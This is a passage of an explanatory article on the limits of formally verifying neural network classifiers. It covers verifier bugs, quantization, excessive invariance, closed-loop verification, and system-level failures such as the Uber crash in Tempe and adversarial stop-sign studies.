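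Another design uses a mixed-integer solver to find the exact distance to the nearest change of label and sets ε slightly below it. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust cases. Marabou wrongly reported five as not robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Numerical tolerances caused many of the false reports, for instance when ε was 99.9% of the exact distance.

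When they instead set ε slightly above the exact distance, they found that a popular verifier, which they do not name, produced a false proof. To prove that a 7 keeps its label, a verifier has to rule out the nine other digits. With one optional step switched on, this verifier appeared to return only the result for the last digit it checked, so it could return a result of "robust" even after finding that another digit was possible. Its developers have fixed this.

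Some of the planted answers are less certain than others. For 22 cases with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues confirmed robustness only by a numerical search that found no change of label. The exact distances come from a solver that works with tolerances, which matters when ε is very close to the limit.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof for a separate program to check. For the small network at ε = 0.45, the proof would have two cases, x₁ at least x₂ and x₁ smaller than x₂, with a positive lower bound on class A's lead in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each bound follows from the limits on the readings. For a larger network, the proof lists which units the verifier split and how to combine the constraints in each case. Because the checker doesn't have to find these, which is the hard part of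 the verifier's work, it can be a short program that calculates with exact fractions, although a proof with millions of cases may take a long time to check.

Such a checker would have exposed the unnamed verifier's error, because no valid proof could rule out a digit that was possible. It would catch the error with averaging layers only if it independently determined what such a layer computes. Neither check would cover rounding in the deployed program unless the proof described that program's arithmetic.

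Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers and cannot check most others. The 2026 competition required evidence for counterexamples but not for proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Smaller weights and altered inputs

Large rounding failures occur only in unusual networks, and the known verifier bugs affect particular layers or settings. Changes to the model or its input between verification and use are much more common. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory and power. If the weights run from −1 to 1, each of 255 equal steps is 0.0078 wide, and rounding can move each weight by up to 0.0039. For a unit with 784 inputs, all equal to 1, the weighted sum can change by up to 3.1. Most of the errors cancel, so a typical change would be about 0.06, which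 is still larger than the worst 32-bit rounding error in the earlier example, 0.005.

The quantized network is therefore a different function, and a proof about the original does not apply to it. Unlike sensor noise, the changes to the weights are fixed and known, so an engineer can verify the quantized network directly. Quantization can also remove the problem with the order of addition, because sums of whole numbers are exact in any order as long as they fit in the available memory. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a possible route to practically sound verification. Low precision does not make proofs easy, however. In the 2026 competition, no tool proved any image robust for the traffic sign classifiers, which store most of their weights as +1 or −1.

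Processing the input before it reaches the model can enlarge the noise. Suppose the sensor's noise is at most ε per pixel. Resizing by averaging blocks of pixels cannot increase that limit, but doubling the contrast doubles it. Some resizing methods also sharpen the picture, for example by adding 1.2 times one pixel to −0.1 times each of its two neighbours. The noise can then reach (1.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)ε = 1.4ε, so a proof for a noise radius of 0.05 at the model's input covers sensor noise only up to about 0.036.

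Compression is harder to account for because it involves rounding. JPEG represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds a strength to multiples of 40, a tiny change in the original picture can move the rounded strength to the next multiple and change some pixels by nearly 10 grey levels. A proof that allows one grey level of noise after compression may therefore not cover even one grey level of noise at the sensor.

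The competition's benchmark for indoor object classifiers represented camera movement as limits on the model's input. The limits were calculated from a detailed 3D model of a room and specified how dark and how bright each pixel could become as the camera moved. The verifier then checked every combination of pixel values within those limits. Many of these combinations are pictures that no camera movement could produce, so a proof may fail even when the classifier is robust to the movement itself. If the limits are right, a successful proof covers the movement.

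An engineer who sets ε from measured sensor noise should likewise measure the noise in the values that reach the model, after all resizing and compression. The measurements have to cover different scenes and lighting, because compression affects each picture differently, and they have to be repeated whenever the camera's software changes.

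## What can a robust classifier still get wrong?

A robust classifier can still be wrong even if the verifier has no bugs, the deployed program matches the verified model, and ε covers all the noise that reaches it. For example, a collision detector that ignores its six readings and always returns a score of 0 for "collision" and 1 for "no collision" will never detect a collision, but it satisfies both properties that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define. It is robust because noise cannot change its label, however large ε is, and it has plausibility of range because its scores always lie between 0 and 1.

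On a connected domain, a classifier that uses more than one label cannot be globally robust, so only constant classifiers like this detector satisfy the robustness property as written. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier to argue that accuracy and resistance to noise are not enough, and that researchers should also measure whether the label changes when it should.

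The usual reply, that nobody reports robustness on its own, is weaker for rare events such as card fraud and collisions. Certified accuracy counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so a constant classifier scores badly on a balanced test set. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a 1, so a classifier that always answers "1" has a certified accuracy of 11.35% at every noise radius. But if one encounter in a thousand ends in a collision, a detector that always answers "no collision" has a certified accuracy of 99.9%.

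### Stable but wrong

Certified accuracy excludes stable errors only where the correct label is known. The runway classifier from Airbus mislabelled 197 of its 1,342 test images, and the verification left those images out. The classifier may well give some of them the same wrong label under every permitted disturbance. On a real taxiway nobody supplies the correct label, so a program that checked each new image for robustness could confirm that noise does not affect the label, but not that the label is correct.

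Engineers can at least try to rule out the worst confusions. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. "Targeted robustness" requires only that no permitted noise changes a "fast" prediction to "slow". Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen similarly suggest that a designer might let noise change the label "dog" to "cat" but not to "truck". A verifier then has to exclude only one wrong label instead of all of them. Someone must still have checked the label of the input from which the proof starts.

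### Between and beyond the test points

A local proof covers the noise set of one input, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that choosing which inputs to check is a problem. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that neighbourhoods of MNIST training images cover 0% of the test images. In one example, the training image closest to a test image has a misclassified neighbour at a distance of 0.2, and the test image is much farther away. A neighbourhood with a provable label must exclude the misclassified neighbour, so it is too small to include the test image.

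The maximum norm explains part of this result. If two people write the same digit with strokes one pixel apart, some pixels differ by almost the full range from black to white. Faster tools won't make the verified neighbourhoods cover differences that large. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, describes a way to save time by verifying similar inputs together, but it still yields a finite list of neighbourhoods.

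A classifier's measured robustness can also depend on which points happen to be in the test set. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) give an example of a decision tree that is robust on 70% of one test set and 40% of another close to it. They propose a stricter property, resilience, which requires the classifier to label a test input correctly throughout its noise set. The classifier must also be stable at every other input in a surrounding neighbourhood, since the test set might have contained any of those inputs instead.

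The threshold classifier has its boundary at 0.5. With ε = 0.1, it is robust at 0.38, because noise can move that input only as far as 0.48. With a neighbourhood of 0.05 on either side, it is not resilient there, because the test set could just as easily have contained 0.43, which noise can move to 0.53. If the noise set and the neighbourhood are both boxes, resilience at a test point is equivalent to labelling the point correctly and being locally robust there at the sum of the two radii, here 0.15. Checking resilience therefore covers a margin around each test point but leaves the inputs beyond it unchecked.

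A more useful part of the method needs no test data. Calzavara and colleagues analyze the trees alone to find a region in which noise cannot change the label. Finding the whole region would take too long for a large ensemble, so they find a part that certainly lies inside it. The deployed program can then check each input as it arrives, return the label if the input is inside that part, and abstain otherwise. Nobody has to guess in advance which inputs will occur, and the method works for an existing classifier without retraining. However, the program sometimes abstains when it doesn't need to.

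Grese and Pasareanu describe a similar guard for neural networks. A program groups the data into clusters with a single label each, and a verifier finds how far from each cluster's centre the label provably holds. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies a related idea to software that detects faults in reaction wheels, which spin to turn a satellite. The whole algorithm is too complex to verify, so the engineers define sets of inputs for which its classification is certain.

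Geng and colleagues define their regions by which units inside the network are on or off. In the small network from the verification examples, class A's lead is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Whenever the first unit is on and the second is off, the lead is x₁ + x₂, which is positive, so the label is A. This "activation pattern" guarantees the label across an unlimited wedge of inputs instead of a small box. For a real network, they look for units that are on, or off, in at least a chosen share of the training images of one digit. They then use a verifier to check whether every input with that pattern is labeled as that digit.

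A verified pattern covered up to 84% of test images. With the share set at 99%, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images matched their own digit's pattern, and there were only 24 matches with a wrong digit's pattern. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few units as possible, because a pattern with fewer conditions admits more inputs.

But the patterns come from the network under test, so they can carry over its mistakes. One test image that MNIST labels as a 7 falls in the verified region for 1. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the data set. They may be right about that image, but the proof can't confirm it, because it establishes only what the network will answer.

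Global verification covers every input at once, except those the network classifies with low confidence. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues published a method that raised the size of network that global verification can handle from 15 ReLU units to 500. One of their networks recognises what a person is doing, such as walking or standing, from 561 sensor values between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.001, they proved in 1.4 seconds that noise cannot change any label with a confidence above 0.6. At ε = 0.01, they could prove this only for confidence above 0.99. For a deeper network that advises aircraft, the proof at ε = 0.001 took almost two hours for confidence above 0.7. It covered only a small part of the input space, where three of the five inputs could vary by less than 0.1.

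Proofs of global robustness cover inputs that will never occur. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would prefer to cover only meaningful images, but they note that such images generally have no formal description. A global proof is therefore stronger than necessary, and a counterexample may be an image of static. Most verification research still concerns local robustness, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

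### Disturbances outside the noise set

Fog changes a picture much more than sensor noise does. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel equally with a light grey of 0.8. A dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.45, a change of about 89 grey levels, whereas the certified photograph classifiers in the 2026 verification competition allow for at most eight. Raising ε to 0.35 would bring this fog inside the box, but as with the white dot beside the digit, a box that large would also contain pictures with no visible object.

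Giving fog its own noise set works better, with density as the only parameter, as with brightness. Such narrow noise sets can also allow exact results. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested a small digit classifier against a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre of the image. Within three hours, their program found the exact confidence above which the square can never make the classifier read a "2" as a "3".

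This approach depends on people thinking of the disturbance first. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) mentions a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. It notes that a human tester would struggle to come up with such a case, because it combines particular surroundings with a particular driving situation.

An unknown object is even harder to handle, because the image itself has no noise. A digit classifier that receives the letter Q has to return a digit, and that digit may be very stable. Robustness can even increase as inputs become less plausible. In the small network, the readings 1.0 and 0.5 get label A, which is stable for noise below 0.5. If a faulty sensor multiplies both readings by 100, the label is still A and is now stable for noise below 50. A guard that checks only for stability would accept these readings,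 while one built from regions around known examples would reject them, which is a good reason to prefer regions where sensors can fail.

### Labels that are too stable

A classifier can also keep its label when the correct label has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this in networks with no special training against noise. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its output to the image. The output contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect the label. When they combined one image's scores with a second image's other numbers and ran the network backwards, the resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as the common ResNet-18 design. They also searched for the same weakness in a larger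 standard network and found it.

Those pictures could be very different from the originals, so they don't show that the problem occurs inside a noise set. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues shows that it does. It begins with a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Since most pixels in these images are already close to 0 or 1, noise of 0.4 has almost no effect. But someone could add grey strokes of value 0.4 that make a 1 look like a 4 to people. The classifier would erase those strokes and answer "1".

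For a more general test, Jacobsen and colleagues wrote a program that finds the training image of a different digit that is most similar to a test image, allowing for small shifts and rotations. The program then alters the test image to resemble that training image, within a fixed limit. They showed the altered images to 40 people. When the program could change only a few pixels, about 26 out of 784 on average, people gave 55 of 100 images a new label. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, they relabelled 21 of 100.

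In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues raised the limit to 0.4 and also altered images by hand. People relabelled 37% of the images altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand. The table shows how often two networks agreed with the new labels.

| Images that people relabelled | Ordinary network | Network trained against worst-case noise of 0.3 |
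|---|---|---|
| A few pixels changed | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

The middle row is based on only about 20 images, but every robust network in the study did worse than the ordinary one on all three kinds of change.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On 100 images altered by a program, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the noise set contains images that no longer show the original digit, and the proof guarantees that the network will still give them the original label.

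The obvious remedy is a smaller radius. A limit of 0.4 allows changes of 102 grey levels, and a change of one level will not make anyone mistake a 3 for a 5. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task had networks that could withstand changes as large as 0.4. For photographs, the common research radius of eight levels is closer than one might expect to changes that alter what people see. Their paper cites work in which a carefully chosen pattern of 16 levels made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which 25 levels reliably misled people about small photographs.

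A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always place images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, so anyone could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Ordinary tests can miss excessive stability because data sets contain misleading clues. The number of bright pixels is generally a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and noise of 0.4 hardly affects it. Suppose a classifier receives two readings. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign always gives the true class. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class in 95% of the collected examples. Noise of 0.6 can reverse the first reading's sign but not the second's. Training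 for robustness at that radius therefore favours the second reading, and the classifier will score 95% on similar test data. If the two readings are unrelated in actual use, it will be right half the time. Training on shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

Whether a label should stay the same also depends on why the input changed. For the collision detectors, a shift of 0.05 in a distance reading should leave the label unchanged if it comes from sensor error, but may require a different label if the distance is really different. The detector receives the same numbers in both cases, so training cannot make it right in both, and only a more accurate sensor would help.

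### Requirements taken from the task

Some requirements specify what the answer must be in a situation that engineers can describe. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which is also the source of the aircraft networks in the verification competition. Girard-Satabin and colleagues explain that engineers can write such requirements because every input has a known meaning, such as the position of another aircraft. One requirement in the Reluplex paper is, roughly, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

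A verifier handles this requirement much like a robustness check, since both put limits on the inputs and a condition on the output. But here the limits describe a situation in the air, and the condition is based on what is dangerous in that situation. The requirement therefore applies to every input within the limits, including those that nobody has tested. Adding a second requirement, that the network report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, rules out constant classifiers, because none can meet both.

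Other requirements compare two inputs. In an example from Seshia and colleagues, raising a loan applicant's income, with all else equal, should never turn an approval into a refusal. A classifier that refuses everyone satisfies this requirement, so requirements of this kind must be combined with others.

Requirements can also be poorly chosen. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes that people write most of them by hand and that their quality and relevance are unclear. It proposes deriving them from older algorithms that do the same job, although any mistakes in those algorithms could end up in the requirements.

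For images, the situation a requirement covers is hard to describe. A requirement such as "label every pedestrian as a pedestrian" needs a formula that picks out the images containing pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the original problem. Geng and colleagues say that writing the specification is no easier than programming a solution.

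Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a simulator, because it needs to know where the pedestrians are in order to draw them. In the notation of the scene-based noise sets, where R(s) is the image of a scene s, the requirement on a network f is

for every scene s: f(R(s)) is a correct answer for s

This requires the right answer, unlike robustness to small changes in a scene, and nobody has to label the images. Researchers have used it to verify a toy version of a self-driving car's vision system. As with other proofs about rendered scenes, the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

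An engineer can specify robustness without describing what a pedestrian looks like. Two pictures that differ by a single grey level almost always show the same thing, and when they do, a classifier that gives them different labels is wrong about at least one, even if the engineer doesn't know which. Tramèr and colleagues explain that researchers adopted limits on the size of noise because the broader definition of an error depends on someone who can label any input. There is therefore a strong case for making robustness a partial requirement for every classifier, provided that the noise is too small to change the true label and the input isn't a borderline case. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also treat robustness as a starting point, and list properties that are "meaningful in the context of the problem at hand" among their plans for future work.

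## When does a classifier's error become an accident?

A wrong label does no harm until another part of the system acts on it. In a typical self-driving car, a detector (a classifier that also marks where things are) finds a pedestrian in a camera image. A tracker links this detection to earlier ones and estimates where the person is heading. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and actuators turn the wheels and apply the brakes. The car's movement changes what the camera records next.

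An error can be corrected or become harmless at any of these stages. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, a planner that brakes for both will still stop. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can fill the gap from earlier frames.

Whether an error causes an accident also depends on distance and speed. Suppose a detector can first recognise an obstacle at 45 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 34 metres from 45 mph. If the detector misses the obstacle for the first second, a car travelling at 30 mph still has 32 metres left and stops easily. At 45 mph, it has only 25 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 23 mph.

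### Errors that last

Since a single missed frame rarely matters, the risk depends on how often misses come in long runs. Suppose a detector misses an object in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. If they are fully correlated, so that whatever causes the first miss also causes the next nine, the probability is 10⁻². Partial correlation also makes long runs far more likely than independence does. If each miss makes a miss in the next frame 90% likely, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. At 20 frames per second, ten misses in a row leave the object undetected for half a second.

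The detector is 99% accurate in all three cases, so a test on unrelated photographs would give the same accuracy for each. In use, successive frames show almost the same scene, so glare or an unusual object that causes an error in one frame will probably cause an error in the next.

Robustness to noise doesn't remove the correlation between errors in consecutive frames and may strengthen it. If a classifier is locally robust at one frame and the next frame differs from it by no more than ε, both frames get the same label, whether it is right or wrong. A robust classifier's labels therefore change less often between frames, but its mistakes may last longer, and a tracker that can bridge a brief gap can't correct a mistake that persists.

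### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, includes a log of how the driving software labelled Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

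| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

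The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it usually predicted she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

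The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It would then brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

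The logged speeds show that, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes responded at once. But Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Under those limits the car needed about 40 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software had detected Herzberg more than three seconds before that point.

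The human backup also failed. The operator had looked down towards a phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so again for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB gives this distraction as the probable cause. Its contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", a tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it lists are Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to a single operator per car less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

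A noise-robust classifier could have affected only one of these causes, the changing labels. Steadier labels would have preserved the history of Herzberg's movement. But local robustness covers only small disturbances of one input, and the car travelled about 110 metres between first detection and impact, which changed its view of Herzberg far more than sensor noise would. A steady wrong label might not have helped either, because the software would still have predicted that an "other" would stay still, and might still have predicted that a "vehicle" would follow its lane.

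Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. It also allowed the car to brake as hard as its limits permit even when braking can make a collision less severe but can't prevent it. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Fooling the detector without fooling the car

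Researchers can use a simulator to repeat the same situation with and without an error. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied printed patterns that stop a detector from recognising a stop sign. The team filmed signs with these patterns at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range. They then dropped detections at those rates in a simulator and passed the rest to a tracker, planner and controller based on real driving software.

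The five attacks made detectors miss the stop sign between 5% and 71% of the time, averaged over distance. Yet the simulated car never ran the sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked best at long range, and the tracker always picked up the sign before the car had to brake. Under one attack, the detector found the sign in only 38% of frames from 20 to 25 metres away, but in 90% from 15 to 20 metres, and at 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop.

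The team then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where a miss affects braking. For one detector, the average miss rate rose from 41% to 62%, while the share of trials in which the car ran the stop sign at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. An average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how often accidents happen.

Braking strength also mattered. In another test at 35 mph, the original attack on the same detector made the car run the sign in 20% of runs when it braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². The car needs 36 metres to stop with the gentler braking and 20 with the harder. The detector seldom found the attacked sign beyond 30 metres but usually found it within 25, so only the harder-braking car could detect the sign that late and still stop in time.

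The 0% result may be too reassuring, because the simulator dropped detections at random. Suppose a tracker discards a sign after six misses in a row, one of the settings in the study. If misses are independent and the miss rate is 60%, the probability that six given frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Real misses of the same sign probably cluster, which would make the tracker discard it more often.

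*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later study by an overlapping team, tested attacks on real cars. It tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method and vehicle across four commercial car models. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The study also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

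Suppose there are 20 such moments and they are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it at all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of fooling the detector at each moment fools it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Remembering signs protects the car against misses but makes false detections last longer. Whether that is safer overall depends on which error is more dangerous, for example missing a stop sign or braking suddenly for one that isn't there.

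Some newer driving programs use one large network to turn sensor data into a driving plan, so fewer separate stages can catch an error. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such programs on a 1,130-metre simulated route while disturbing their camera images. It scored each drive out of 100 and deducted points for collisions, traffic violations and failing to finish. One program, Transfuser, scored 100 without disturbances and 23 when an attack could change each colour value in every frame by up to 4 levels out of 255. That limit is half the largest radius at which the certified photograph classifiers in the 2026 verification competition were checked. Heavy blur in every frame cut Transfuser's score to 0.1, and blur in one frame out of eleven cut it to 36.

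Interfuser, which includes a separate safety controller, generally lost less. But it drove so cautiously that even without disturbances it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Some of the results are erratic. For instance, the 4-level attack did more damage to Transfuser when applied to every fourth frame than when applied to every frame. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on whether a disturbance covers something important at a critical moment. The scores also seem to come from single drives, so small differences between settings mean little.

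### An aircraft that misreads its position

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often perception errors cause the whole system to fail. The paper studies TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. The researchers sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings, which turns the network into a classifier. On 11,108 pictures, it got the position right 62% of the time and the heading right 70% of the time.

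A table of probabilities replaces the camera and the network. The probabilities come from counts of how often the network output each state for each true state. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified its heading correctly 67.5% of the time. Combining this table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement gives a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program can then calculate how likely the chain is to reach a failure.

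The published probabilities are enough to work out the first two steps by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight should keep going straight, but because of misreadings the controller steers it straight only 61% of the time. It turns right 27% of the time and left 12%. After a mistaken right turn, the heading becomes excessive only if the controller turns right again, with probability 3.7%. A second left turn after a mistaken left turn is far less likely. The chance of an excessive heading after two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%, although the first action is wrong 39% of the time. The controller can usually correct its mistake at the next picture.

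This calculation assumes that the second picture is drawn independently of the first. If the cause of the first mistaken right turn persisted and always caused another, the chance of failure would be about 27%. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that test pictures are drawn independently from the conditions of use and that those conditions do not change over time.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the pictures into bright and dark ones in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, a follow-up co-authored by Păsăreanu. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far within 40 steps, assuming it was very likely to start on the centre line, pointing straight.

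| Lighting over 40 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn anew at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the figure for all the pictures pooled, as if the light could change at random from one step to the next. That figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. The separate figures are also more useful, because an operator could allow the system only in good light. Watson and colleagues warn that the probabilities come from simplified models and should not be taken literally, but the gap between bright and dark is large enough to take seriously.

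A more cautious approach makes no assumption about how often the network is wrong. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the rest of the taxiing system as if TaxiNet's estimates could be arbitrarily bad. It notes that the aircraft can reach an error state even though the estimates always lie within the safe range. Meeting a bound like the "plausibility of range" that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked therefore does not ensure that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

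### Proving that the whole loop is safe

Closed-loop verification proves a property of the whole system formed by a controller and the machine it controls. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions and speeds within certain limits. It calculates every command the controller could give in those states, then every state the machine could reach before the next command, and repeats this step by step. If none of these reachable states is unsafe, the system is safe for the whole period checked.

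Suppose a cart is *e* metres from the centre of its lane. At each step a network estimates *e*, with an error of at most 0.4 metres, and the controller moves the cart back by half the estimate. The new distance is then at most

½|e| + 0.2

A cart that starts within 1 metre of the centre will be within 0.7 metres after one step, 0.55 after two and 0.475 after three. It can never leave the 1-metre band, even if every estimate has the largest possible error. The proof needs only a limit on the network's error, which a verifier that checks only the network might supply.

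A cruder calculation fails to prove this. If the verifier records only that *e* lies between −1 and 1 and that the correction lies between −0.7 and 0.7, it has to allow for a distance of 1.7 metres after one step and 2.75 metres after the next. These bounds are too wide because they ignore how the correction depends on the cart's position. Interval bounds inside a network also ignore such dependencies, but here the excess grows with every step as well, which makes long periods hard to verify. Tools therefore describe the sets of possible states in more detail to preserve these dependencies.

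*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of such tools. In 2026, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed, and the car ahead, 79 to 100 metres away, suddenly slows down. The tool must prove that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. In another, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, based on the relative altitude of another aircraft, the pilot's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet.

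These controllers receive a few numbers with clear physical meanings. Tools that check a network on its own can handle some much larger networks, such as the image classifier with 138 million parameters in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. A controller that uses a camera is harder to verify, partly because of the network's size and partly because a closed-loop proof requires a model of which images each physical state could produce. Watson and colleagues note that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially in changing surroundings.

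A closed-loop proof can also differ from the real system in its timing. Sasaki and colleagues mention that one of the four tools, immrax, models the controller as updating its command continuously, although the benchmarks specify a fixed interval between commands. Its proofs are therefore about systems slightly different from the benchmarks.

### Backups and monitors

A system can also be safe with a fragile classifier if something else catches the errors. Suppose a detector misses one hazard in 1,000 and so does a backup. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard one time in a million. But if one in twenty of the detector's misses has a cause that also makes the backup fail, both miss about 50 hazards in a million. Making the backup more accurate in other situations would then hardly lower that rate.

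The Tempe car had an independent backup, Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup turned it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. According to the NTSB, Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

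Human supervision is a weaker backup than it may seem. If a supervisor looks away a third of the time, at least a third of sudden hazards will arise while nobody is watching. Supervisors can also grow complacent and watch even less as the machine improves, because they seldom have to step in.

A monitor can look for signs that the classifier is unreliable. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on the values inside TaxiNet, which rejected 18% of the pictures. Heading accuracy on the remaining pictures rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of failure fell. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it stops the aircraft after too many consecutive rejections. The probabilistic model treats rejections as independent, so the probability of three in a row is 0.179³, or 0.6%. At dusk, three successive pictures might easily all be rejected, and the aircraft would stop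 far more often than the model predicts. That may be safe, but only if the aircraft can safely stop at that point on the taxiway.

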